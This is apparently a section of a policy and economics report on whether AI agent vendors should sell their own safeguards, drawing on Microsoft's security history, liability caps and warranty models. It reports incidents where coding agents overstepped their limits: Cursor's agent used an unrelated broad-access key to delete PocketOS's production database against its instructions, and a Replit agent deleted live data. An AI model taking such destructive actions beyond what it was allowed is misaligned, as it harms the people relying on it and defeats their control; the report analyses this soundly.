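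Researchers disagreed about how much harm auditors' fees for non-audit services had done. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found signs that companies that paid their auditors more for these services manipulated their earnings more. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between the fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

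Public companies must buy audits, and investors who never chose the auditor rely on its opinion. A deployer buys a safeguard mostly to protect itself, and can choose another if it has the information to compare them. The case for banning vendors from selling both the agent and its safeguard is therefore weaker than the case for a similar ban in auditing, except where an agent's errors mainly harm outsiders.

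A safeguard also has to work faster than an auditor, who examines records after the fact, when a few weeks' delay does little harm. It often has to stop an email or a payment within seconds, which is easier for the company that built the agent. A ban could also prohibit protections that everyone wants vendors to include, such as a free way to block an agent. If vendors responded by building the same checks into the agent and raising its price, the ban would achieve little.

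A narrower rule would fit better, one that let vendors keep selling real-time safeguards but required an independent company to periodically examine a random sample of the agent's tasks and report the agent's error rate and the safeguard's catch rate to the deployer. At an error rate of 2 percent, a sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 40 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.4 and 2.6 percent. Measuring the catch rate that precisely would take a larger sample, since only the tasks with errors count. The independent company would also need complete records of what the agent did, so even this limited separation depends on Microsoft giving outsiders access.

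## Microsoft's earlier sales of security for its own software

Microsoft has charged for protection against weaknesses in its own software before. From 2006 it sold antivirus for Windows, and until 2023 its cloud email customers paid extra for a detailed log of who had opened their messages. Microsoft later made both free. Competition for Windows customers probably explains much of the antivirus decision. The log became free only after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the US Commerce Secretary's mailbox.

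### Antivirus for Windows

Viruses and worms plagued Windows users in the early 2000s, and other companies had built a business on stopping them. Yankee Group analysts put that business at $3.6 billion a year, according to *Microsoft Turns On OneCare; McAfee Follows Suit* (Hines, 2006). Microsoft bought an antivirus company in 2003 and a maker of antispyware tools in late 2004. It announced OneCare in 2005 and began selling it on May 30, 2006. OneCare cost $49.95 a year and gave a household antivirus, antispyware, a firewall and backups for up to three computers.

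Before Microsoft released the product, Bradner (2005) asked in *An inherent conflict of interest* why customers should pay extra to fix a problem Microsoft had caused. Bradner noted that Microsoft could sell more subscriptions by delaying repairs to Windows, and added, not very seriously, that it would never do that. But Bradner accepted that nobody may be able to remove all the bugs from Windows, in which case charging for protection could be reasonable.

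Others thought Microsoft had a strong incentive to make Windows safer. MIT Technology Review's *Is Microsoft’s AntiVirus Strategy Secure?* quotes the security consultant Peter Lindstrom, who called the worry about a conflict of interest "ridiculous". Michael Cusumano, a professor at MIT, said that the more trouble people had with Windows security, the more likely they were to switch to Linux or a Mac.

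Some rough figures support Cusumano. A million OneCare subscriptions at full price would have brought in about $50 million a year. Microsoft's Windows division had revenue of about $13 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2006, so losing 0.4 percent of Windows sales would have cost as much as those subscriptions earned. Even the whole $3.6 billion market was little more than a quarter of Windows revenue. People also bought antivirus software for reasons other than bugs, since a lot of malicious software gets in by tricking the user.

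Leaving Windows meant replacing programs and often the computer, so Microsoft lost sales over a flaw only if it was very troublesome. People left its web browser, Internet Explorer, more readily because switching was free. In the month after the rival browser Firefox came out in late 2004, Internet Explorer's share of US browser use fell by about one percentage point, to 91.8 percent.

Once OneCare was on sale, competitors complained that it was too cheap. *Is Microsoft Security Pricing Predatory?* (Naraine, 2006) reports that Alex Eckelberry, president of Sunbelt Software, said OneCare cost 29 to 44 percent less than its rivals and accused Microsoft of trying to drive out weaker competitors. John Pescatore, a Gartner analyst, replied that Eckelberry had ignored the large rebates that Symantec and McAfee gave in shops. The next year Symantec was charging $79.99 for a similar product, according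 to ABC News' *Symantec CEO Blasts Microsoft Pricing Practices*, and Symantec's chief executive said Microsoft's pricing had looked monopolistic "to some of us".

The two complaints are hard to combine because a company should charge a lot for protection if it wants to profit from its own flaws, but little if it wants to ruin its rivals. Microsoft could have charged little at first and a lot later, but it never raised the price. In November 2008 it announced that it would stop selling OneCare, and in September 2009 it released a free replacement, Microsoft Security Essentials. Since Windows 8 came out in 2012, Windows has included antivirus software called Defender.

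From then on, Microsoft still received complaints about infected home computers but earned no subscription fees for protecting them. Rival security companies were worse off, as Bradner had expected when he wrote that they would prefer a paid Microsoft product to a free one inside Windows. Microsoft shifted its security sales to business customers, who still pay for the more advanced versions of Defender.

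### Did OneCare slow the work on Windows?

If OneCare had weakened Microsoft's interest in fixing Windows, the work should have slackened around 2005 or 2006. The dates don't fit that.

| Year | Work on Windows itself | Microsoft's antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bill Gates tells staff to put security before new features, and Windows developers spend about two months reviewing their code | None |
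| 2004 | An update to Windows XP turns on the firewall by default, and Microsoft makes its secure-development process mandatory | None on sale |
| 2006–2007 | Microsoft releases Windows Vista, the first version built entirely under that process | OneCare, $49.95 a year |
| 2009 | Microsoft releases Windows 7 | Security Essentials, free |
| 2012 | Microsoft releases Windows 8 | Part of Windows |

Microsoft's secure-development program began four years before OneCare went on sale and continued for as long as OneCare was sold. Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in Vista in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. These counts depend on how hard researchers look, and nobody knows how secure Vista would have been if Microsoft had never sold antivirus. Still, there is no sign that the company neglected Windows to sell OneCare.

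The conflict of interest may instead have made Microsoft slower to include antivirus protection in Windows by default, because it had a product to sell. Microsoft owned antivirus technology from 2003, but Vista came with only antispyware, and Windows had no built-in antivirus until 2012. Antitrust law is at least as good an explanation, since regulators in several places had told Microsoft to stop adding functions to Windows that other companies were already selling. Still, a vendor that sells a paid safeguard for AI agents could cause harm by leaving a useful protection out of the basic product, even if it works hard on the model.

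### Why the market gives too little security

Two problems make security hard to buy and sell. One is that buyers can't judge how good it is. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* explains this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell for that, so only the bad cars are left and the price drops to $1,000.

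Software buyers are in much the same position. Anderson and Moore add in *The Economics of Information Security* that even the vendor often doesn't know how secure its product is. Buyers won't pay more for security they can't see, so vendors have little reason to invest in it, as in Case B of the worked model.

The other problem is that the party able to prevent a failure often doesn't bear the loss. Anderson's best example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore explain that British bank staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. The worked model includes only how much a vendor would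 spend to prevent errors, but the banks' experience suggests that liability also affects how well a company spends the money.

Some losses fall on third parties. Anderson notes that a computer owner might spend $100 on antivirus to protect their own machine but not even $1 to stop hackers from using it to attack Amazon. This is a good argument for free antivirus, because each protected computer makes the others a little safer.

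Independent testing could help buyers judge security, but only if the tester has no reason to please the vendor. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson says this encourages vendors to shop around for whoever will give the product "the easiest ride". Anderson and Moore cite a study of websites in which about 3 percent of all sites were malicious, compared with 8 percent of those certified by one large provider. If an outside company measures the error rates of AI agents, the deployer or a regulator should choose it.

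### The log that cost extra

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began breaking into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had a signing key Microsoft created in 2016. A cloud service uses such a key to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who has the key can forge them. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed it to open business and government mailboxes too. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could get into almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

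The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that checked for unusual entries in a log recording each time someone opened a mailbox item. The rule raised several alerts on June 16, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day. The department had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government license.

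The Commerce Department had a cheaper license. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on June 23 and at first said that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but records later showed that they had got in on June 6. Microsoft turned on the detailed log for Commerce, but the log captured only new activity. Microsoft had never collected the older entries for customers without the premium license, so Commerce couldn't fully assess the damage. British investigators had the same difficulty because none of the British victims had the detailed log.

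If Microsoft had given all its customers the log in 2022, most of the victims would probably still have missed the attack, though they could have worked out afterwards what the hackers had read. According to the Board, few organizations analyzed the log in detail, and smaller ones would have struggled to do so. State Department staff, by contrast, had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

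State's license also protected customers that had not paid for one. After State's report, Microsoft found the other 21 organizations and shut the hackers out. If each customer that watches its log independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing an attack like this, the chance that nobody notices falls from 90 percent with one customer watching to 35 percent with ten. But a customer deciding whether to pay for the log considers only its own benefit, so charging for it leaves too few customers watching.

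Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had over several years identified logs that were critical for detecting attacks but cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise license. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023, and by July 20 it had agreed to give many customers more of these logs for free. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* presents the change as a response to more frequent attacks by foreign governments and says it followed close coordination with customers and CISA.

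Microsoft added the log of email access and more than 30 other types of record to the standard tier and doubled the time it keeps them to 180 days, according to Redmond Magazine's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023). Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reports that a group of federal agencies tested the wider logs for six months before all agencies got them. Microsoft still charges for some logging features, including longer storage and faster access to the data, but no longer for the email log used to detect Storm-0558.

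### What the Board blamed

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys by hand in 2021, after a large cloud outage, and had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, so the 2016 key was still valid in 2023. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months. When the Board finished its work, the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

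The Board recommended that cloud companies include basic audit logs at no extra charge. It also suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new cloud features until security had improved substantially. Microsoft responded that it would "implement even more robust sensors and logs" (Fortune, 2024). In May 2024 Satya Nadella told employees to choose security over any conflicting priority, much as Gates had in 2002. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The Board can't check the results, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

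The Board gives seven reasons for its verdict, and none concerns Microsoft's income from security products. It describes a company that gave security too low a priority. The argument about paid safeguards would predict this, but a company that sold no safeguards could have made the same mistakes. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but nobody outside Microsoft could see that a key was too old.

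### The Ascension attack

Nadella said in January 2023 that Microsoft's security business had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous 12 months, about a tenth of the company's revenue and twice the figure announced two years earlier. The total includes revenue from products that manage identities and protect other companies' software, so only part of it depends on weaknesses in Microsoft's own software.

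Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, thinks Microsoft profits from its own failures. In a September 2025 letter, he asked the FTC to investigate the company, which he compared to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". His main example in the letter, which is described in Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025), is a May 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a hospital company, that exposed the private medical and insurance data of nearly 5.6 million people.

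According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft* (2025), the Ascension hack began when a contractor clicked on a malicious link in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The hackers then used a technique called Kerberoasting to reach the most sensitive parts of Ascension's network. In this technique, an attacker with an ordinary account asks a company's login server for a ticket to a service. The server encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the service, and the attacker can then guess passwords on another computer until one decrypts the ticket. RC4, a 1980s encryption method that Windows still supported by default, makes each guess quick.

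Wyden's staff urged Microsoft in July 2024 to warn its customers. In October the company published advice on its blog and said it planned an update to remove RC4. Eleven months later it had not released the update.

Microsoft told Reuters that RC4 made up less than 0.1 percent of its traffic and that switching it off completely "would break many customer systems". The small share of traffic is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker can ask for an RC4 ticket even if nobody else on the network uses RC4. Breaking customer systems is a real difficulty, since customers whose old programs stopped working would blame Microsoft at once, while a hospital that left RC4 on might never be attacked.

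Reuters reported that Microsoft would disable RC4 by default in certain Windows products from the first quarter of 2026. In December 2025 the company made a broader promise that login servers would stop using RC4 by the middle of 2026 unless a customer explicitly allowed it. Updates in January 2026 started warning administrators about accounts that still depended on RC4. Even on that schedule, the change would come about two years after Wyden's staff raised the problem. The FTC acknowledged the senator's letter but declined to comment.

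Wyden's comparison of Microsoft to an arsonist implies intent, but he actually accuses the company of negligence. Concern about compatibility explains the delay over RC4 at least as well as a wish to sell security products does. Still, the complaint about who pays is fair. Microsoft would have angered some customers by changing the default earlier, but leaving it in place did far greater harm to Ascension and its patients, who had no say in the decision.

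Wyden had made a similar complaint about logs in a 2023 letter. He said that after an earlier attack, Microsoft had blamed customers for using the default logging settings that Microsoft had chosen (summarized in Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, 2023).

### Why Microsoft stopped charging

Symantec, McAfee and many smaller companies also sold antivirus for Windows, so Microsoft could never charge much more than they did. But only Microsoft could log who had opened a mailbox on its own servers. Its position with these logs was more like Kodak's with spare parts, because an unhappy customer could only pay or move its email to another company.

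Virus infections were also easier to notice than missing logs. Millions of people knew that their computers had caught a virus, and many blamed Windows, but hardly anyone outside the security profession knew that a basic license left out the log of mailbox access until hackers had used the gap. Microsoft stopped charging for antivirus though no one disaster had forced it to. CISA raised concerns about the logs over several years, with less visible effect than nine days of bad publicity.

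AI agents are more like the cloud service than Windows in 2006, because they usually run on the vendor's servers. The vendor therefore decides which records of an agent's work a deployer can see and what they cost. If a deployer has to pay extra for a full record of what the agent did, it may be unable to work out how an error happened, as Commerce was. A vendor could reasonably charge for analyzing the record, but the record should come with the agent.

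### Competition, informed buyers and security spending

More competition and better-informed customers might not have solved the problem at Microsoft. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) finds that neither is a reliable remedy when companies compete on price.

The model has two companies with rival products, and each company chooses what share σ of its vulnerabilities to fix. Hackers prefer popular products, which offer more victims, and avoid well-protected ones. The expected number of successful attacks on a product is *h*(1 − σ)²*n*, where *n* is its share of the customers and *h* is what a hacker gains per customer. The factor 1 − σ is squared because better security both discourages attacks and makes the remaining ones fail more often. Each successful attack costs the company *D* and each of its customers *C*. Only a share *m* of customers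 can judge security and take it into account.

When the companies charge for their products, each fixes this share of its vulnerabilities:

σ = *h*(4*D* − *mC*) / [6*k* + *h*(4*D* − *mC*)]

Here *k* measures how expensive it is to fix vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities that would be best to fix, for companies and customers together, is *h*(*C* + 2*D*) / [2*k* + *h*(*C* + 2*D*)]. If *h*, *k*, *C* and *D* all equal 1, that share is 60 percent, but the companies fix 40 percent if no customer can judge security and 33 percent if every customer can.

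When more customers pay attention to security, two competing companies have a stronger reason not to improve it, because of how those customers affect prices. Informed customers know that a popular product attracts hackers, so a company that cuts its price to win them over also makes its product less appealing to these customers. Price cuts therefore bring in fewer customers than they otherwise would, and both companies keep their prices high. If one company improves its security, popularity becomes less dangerous, the two compete harder on price, and both earn less.

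This result depends on the companies competing for the same customers. When de Cornière and Taylor assume that better security also brings new customers into the market, informed buyers can raise spending on security, though it stays below the best level. The result also changes for companies funded by advertising. They have no prices to protect, so they use security to attract informed users and may spend too much on it.

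A monopolist can choose a better level of security than two competitors would. In the 2021 version of the paper, de Cornière and Taylor show that if enough customers can judge security, a monopolist lowers its price to compensate them for the risk. Each improvement in security then lets it charge everyone more, so it chooses the best level. If too few customers can judge security, the monopolist ignores those who can and spends too little on it.

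Wyden blames Microsoft's near-monopoly for its poor security, and the model offers only limited support for that view. But the model assumes that informed customers can see exactly how secure a product is, and real customers can't. The State Department's security staff were about as well informed as customers get, and even they couldn't have known about an old signing key. De Cornière and Taylor cite one study of real markets in which software companies released security patches faster when they faced more competition, and another that found the opposite.

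Neither company in the model sells a separate safeguard, yet both spend too little on security. So weak security at Microsoft is not, on its own, evidence that the company wanted to sell more protection. The model also suggests that making a vendor pay for its customers' losses may not be enough. In the example, where half the customers are informed and none are compensated, the fine that produces the best level of security is 1.375 per successful attack, but the attacked company's customers lose only 0.5 in total. In the worked model of AI agents, a vendor that bore the whole loss had the right incentive, but that model had only one vendor, so the vendor had no price competition to avoid.

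### Charging for the right to refuse protection

Selling security separately doesn't always make customers less safe. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed it. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) proposes that software companies charge customers for the right to decide whether to install patches. Customers who give up that right would pay less and get every update automatically.

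In their model, a single company sells software to people who value it differently. A buyer can test and install patches, leave the software unpatched or accept automatic updates, which sometimes crash a system. Unpatched users endanger one another, because attacks spread more easily when more users are unpatched.

Suppose the software is worth $1,000 to the user who values it most, testing and installing patches costs $500, and automatic updates cost $100 and cause crashes that destroy 55 percent of the software's value to the user. That loss is very high, but it is one of the values August and colleagues use. If attacks on unpatched computers are severe, the company would charge everyone about $175 when control over patching is free. When it can charge for control, users who keep control pay about $250 and those who give it up still pay about $175. The company's profit rises by about 15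 percent, and the number of unpatched users falls by about a fifth.

Users as a whole don't necessarily gain. In the same example, the share of potential users who test and install patches themselves falls from 27 to 14 percent. Many of them switch to automatic updates to save $75 and then suffer more from crashes. August and colleagues find that the combined benefit to users and the company can fall slightly when automatic updates are cheap, even though the company earns more and fewer computers are unpatched.

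Microsoft did something similar with Windows 10, released in 2015. The Home edition installed updates automatically, while the more expensive Pro edition let users postpone them for longer. With OneCare and the premium logs, by contrast, customers who paid nothing extra went without protection. August and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that when a company sells protection, customers who decline it are unprotected and also put others at risk.

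A vendor of AI agents could include its safeguard in the normal price and charge deployers to switch it off. Suppose the safeguard's delays and false alarms cost a deployer $10 a task. With the worked model's numbers, switching it off at an error rate of 2 percent adds $12 a task to the expected loss, so no deployer would pay to do it. If the vendor halves the agent's error rate, switching the safeguard off adds only $6, and a deployer would pay up to $4 a task to do it. The vendor would therefore gain up to $4 a task from the same improvement that lost a vendor with no liability $6 a task in Case B.

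The deployer's customers could still end up worse off. Uncaught errors cost $8 a task at the higher error rate with the safeguard on, and $10 at the lower rate with it off. The deployer accepts the extra $2 because going without the safeguard saves it $10 in delays and false alarms, but its customers, who didn't make that choice, could bear part of the loss.

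## What contracts and insurance say when an agent makes a costly mistake

In Case B of the worked model, a vendor gains from a more reliable agent only if it pays more than 60 percent of the loss from uncaught errors. Under their standard contracts, leading vendors pay a far smaller share of a large loss, and often none of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

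The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it gave control over everything in the account, including the live data. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

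The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data by Monday, so most of the lasting harm was that weekend's work and disruption. Crane didn't estimate it in dollars. Neither Crane nor Railway mentioned a refund, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). As far as is publicly known, PocketOS and its customers bore the loss, apart from the time Railway's staff spent on the recovery.

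Several parties could have prevented the deletion. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly to its systems took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, presenting Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company already offered keys with narrower permissions, though it concedes that its process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. It also recommended its own agent, which holds destructive operations for a person to review.

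In an earlier case, the vendor did offer some money. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted live data belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who later recovered it by hand. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to "refund him for the trouble". According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

That change probably helped Replit's other customers more than the refund helped Lemkin. But Crane and Lemkin had both written public posts that the head of the company noticed within hours or days, while a deployer with no audience has to rely on its contract.

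### The airline and its chatbot

When an agent's error harms the deployer's own customers, the deployer may have to compensate them. The best-known example involved a small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the discount, but Air Canada offered only a $200 coupon.

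Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

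The well-known Air Canada decision is narrow. It rests on negligence, so a deployer that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. Air Canada also tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and no vendor took part in the case.

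Moffatt waited 15 months for the money, and most people would give up sooner. If one misled customer in 20 won a claim like this, the error would cost the airline an average of about C$41 per misled customer, although each had lost C$651. A deployer that expects so few claims will pay much less for a reliable agent than its customers would want.

### What the standard terms promise

A deployer in Air Canada's position would struggle to recover the money from its vendor under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or error-free. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. It must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover its coding agent, have almost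 the same wording. A deployer can put the warning to users on its website, but the Canadian tribunal was unsympathetic to the idea that customers should double-check what a company tells them.

OpenAI promises its business customers slightly more. The May 2025 version of its services agreement warrants that its services will work as documented in all material respects, but does not warrant that their output will be accurate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add a clause that makes the customer responsible for the actions agents take on its behalf and for supervising those agents as closely as the task requires.

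The agreement can also move a loss from OpenAI to the deployer. If a deployer builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models and a misled shopper sues OpenAI, the deployer has to cover OpenAI's costs and any damages, and the liability cap doesn't limit that amount. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about customer-supplied data or about uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI do protect paying customers against claims that an output infringed a copyright or other intellectual property right. The company will defend the case and pay the damages, with no cap but subject to exceptions. Neither company offers anything similar for a deleted database or a wrong answer.

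### A $500,000 loss

Anthropic and OpenAI limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to vendors' terms, records the same limit in OpenAI's 2026 terms. If a deployer pays either vendor $60,000 a year and the agent makes an error that costs the deployer $500,000, the deployer can recover at most $60,000 and bears the other $440,000.

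The customer may get much less, because Anthropic excludes lost profits, lost revenue and lost data. If $460,000 of the loss is missing sales and data, and $40,000 went to outside engineers for repairs, only the $40,000 could count. A new customer has a lower cap because it has paid less. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, the standard terms for Cursor, cap liability at six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater, though companies can sign a separate agreement.

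| Situation | Most the vendor pays | Vendor's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees, after a full year | $60,000 | 12% |
| Same cap, after three monthly payments | $15,000 | 3% |
| Cap of six months' fees | $30,000 | 6% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees, but only $40,000 of the loss is recoverable | $40,000 | 8% |
| The error breaks no promise in the contract | $0 | 0% |

The case in the last row is probably the most common. A cap limits what a vendor owes once it is liable, but a vendor that never promised accuracy doesn't breach its contract merely because its agent made a mistake. Anysphere goes further by making customers who let Cursor run code without confirmation accept all the risks, including data loss.

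OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, so a customer might recover more if OpenAI knew of a dangerous fault and ignored it. Large customers may also negotiate better terms, and in some places the law overrides parts of a contract. But for a typical deployer with an ordinary error, the vendor's share *s* is close to zero.

Even a liable vendor has little reason to worry about the worst errors, because under a $60,000 cap a $5 million loss costs it no more than a $60,000 one. The cap also falls with the agent's price, so if competition halves the fees, the vendor's maximum payment halves too. A deleted database would still cost the deployer as much as before.

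Vendors can reasonably refuse unlimited liability, because they can't see how much a customer has at stake and a fault in one model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. The cost of full cover depends heavily on how often losses occur. If one deployer in 200 had a $500,000 loss each year, covering those losses would cost $2,500 per deployer annually, or about 4 percent of the fees. If one in 20 did, it would cost $25,000, or 42 percent.

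### When both sides can prevent the loss

A contract that made the vendor pay for everything would give the deployer less reason to take care. PocketOS, for instance, could have kept the powerful key out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere.

Cooper and Ross (1985) studied this situation in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*. The buyer and the seller can each reduce the risk that a product fails, and neither can verify what the other does. Because a full warranty makes the buyer careless and having no warranty makes the seller careless, the best available warranty covers part of the loss. Even then, both sides usually take less care than would be best for them jointly.

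For example, in the worked model without the safeguard, the expected loss is $20 a task. Suppose the vendor can halve the error rate for $1 a task, and the deployer can halve the loss per error for $2 a task, for instance with better backups. If both do so, the expected loss falls to $5 a task, and the total cost, including the $3 they spend on precautions, is $8.

When the deployer is careful, the vendor's effort prevents another $5 of losses, so the vendor will spend its $1 only if it bears at least 20 percent of the loss. When the vendor is careful, the deployer's effort also prevents another $5, so the deployer will spend its $2 only if it bears at least 40 percent. Both will therefore act if the vendor's share is between 20 and 60 percent. In the $500,000 example, the vendor's share is below that range in every row of the table.

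Sometimes no split of the loss gives both the vendor and the deployer enough reason to take precautions. If the precautions cost the vendor $4 and the deployer $3, the vendor would need to bear at least 80 percent of the loss and the deployer at least 60 percent, which is impossible. The cheapest result a split can then achieve is for only the deployer to take precautions. This is a fair defense of contracts that leave the loss with the deployer, but only where prevention is cheap for the deployer and expensive for the vendor. That is true of backups but not of subtle flaws in code the agent wrote, which the deployer may have no practical way to find.

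### Protection with conditions

A vendor can offer more cover without making its customers careless if it pays only those who took specified precautions. In its 2023 Customer Copyright Commitment, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI products, and to pay any resulting judgments, provided that they used the required safeguards.

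Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the requirements for customers who build their own products on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. They must instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright, test whether their product reproduces other people's material, fix any serious problem, and keep a report in case of a claim. If the product writes code, they must also turn on a filter that detects code matching existing public code and another that blocks attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

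The first filter can either block matching code or label it with its license. A customer who chooses labels has to follow the license. If a customer lets the filter run in the background, so that it flags code only after the user receives it, Microsoft won't cover the flagged code unless the customer follows the license. Customers of products with fixed safety systems, such as most Copilots, don't have to meet these requirements.

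Most of this is a reasonable requirement that the customer take care. The filters address the risk Microsoft is covering, and they are settings the customer controls in a service it already uses. Without the condition, a customer could turn the filters off to get faster or less restricted output and leave Microsoft to cover any resulting lawsuits.

The customer also has to prove that it complied, so a small company without its test report could lose its protection. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) warned that the requirement to use the filters and avoid infringing inputs might give Microsoft a "Get Out of Jail Free" card.

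OpenAI's condition is broader. The company withdraws its cover for infringing output if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature that OpenAI provides. The clause doesn't distinguish between free and paid features, so if OpenAI sold a relevant filter as an add-on, a customer who declined it could lose its cover.

OpenAI also withdraws cover if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. A rival's filter that rewrites an answer arguably does both, and so does an engineer who edits the agent's code. Anthropic has a similar exclusion, but it applies only to the extent that the modification or combination gave rise to the claim, so customers can use an outside reviewer with less risk of losing cover.

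A condition is most likely to push customers toward a paid product when the vendor adds it after they have committed. Suppose a vendor promises to pay for all uncaught errors if the deployer uses any safeguard that catches 60 percent of errors. The promise is worth $8 a task. The deployer buys an independent safeguard for $5 a task, which is also what the vendor's safeguard costs to run. Later, the vendor limits the promise to customers who buy its own safeguard. The deployer can keep the independent one and bear the $8 itself, or pay up to $13 for the vendor's. Either way, the deployer loses up to $8 a task and the vendor gains the same amount, although the safeguard catches no more errors than before.

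How easily a vendor can do this depends on the contract. OpenAI may not materially weaken its cover for infringing output without the customer's written agreement. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to meet new requirements for existing products, but changes to its wording can be hard to follow. According to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, in June 2026 Microsoft deleted a paragraph confirming that the commitment covered Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, and didn't mention the deletion in its summary of changes. The cover remained in place.

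The same structure could work for agents' mistakes. A vendor might pay for a deleted database if the deployer had kept a separate backup and limited the agent's access. The vendor could accept any safeguard that catches a stated share of mistakes, so deployers wouldn't have to buy the vendor's own.

### Paying for results

A buyer can also shift losses back to the vendor by paying only when the agent succeeds. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, charged 99 cents per resolved conversation in 2025. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help.

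Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot would probably have met that definition, since Moffatt believed the answer and went to book a flight. Outcome pricing works well for failures that the customer notices immediately, such as an agent that can't find an order, but less well for confident wrong answers, which can look like successes.

The deployer could hold back part of the fee for 90 days and keep it if an error were discovered. That would catch more mistakes, but 99 cents, like the $5 fee in the earlier example, is far less than the loss from a serious error.

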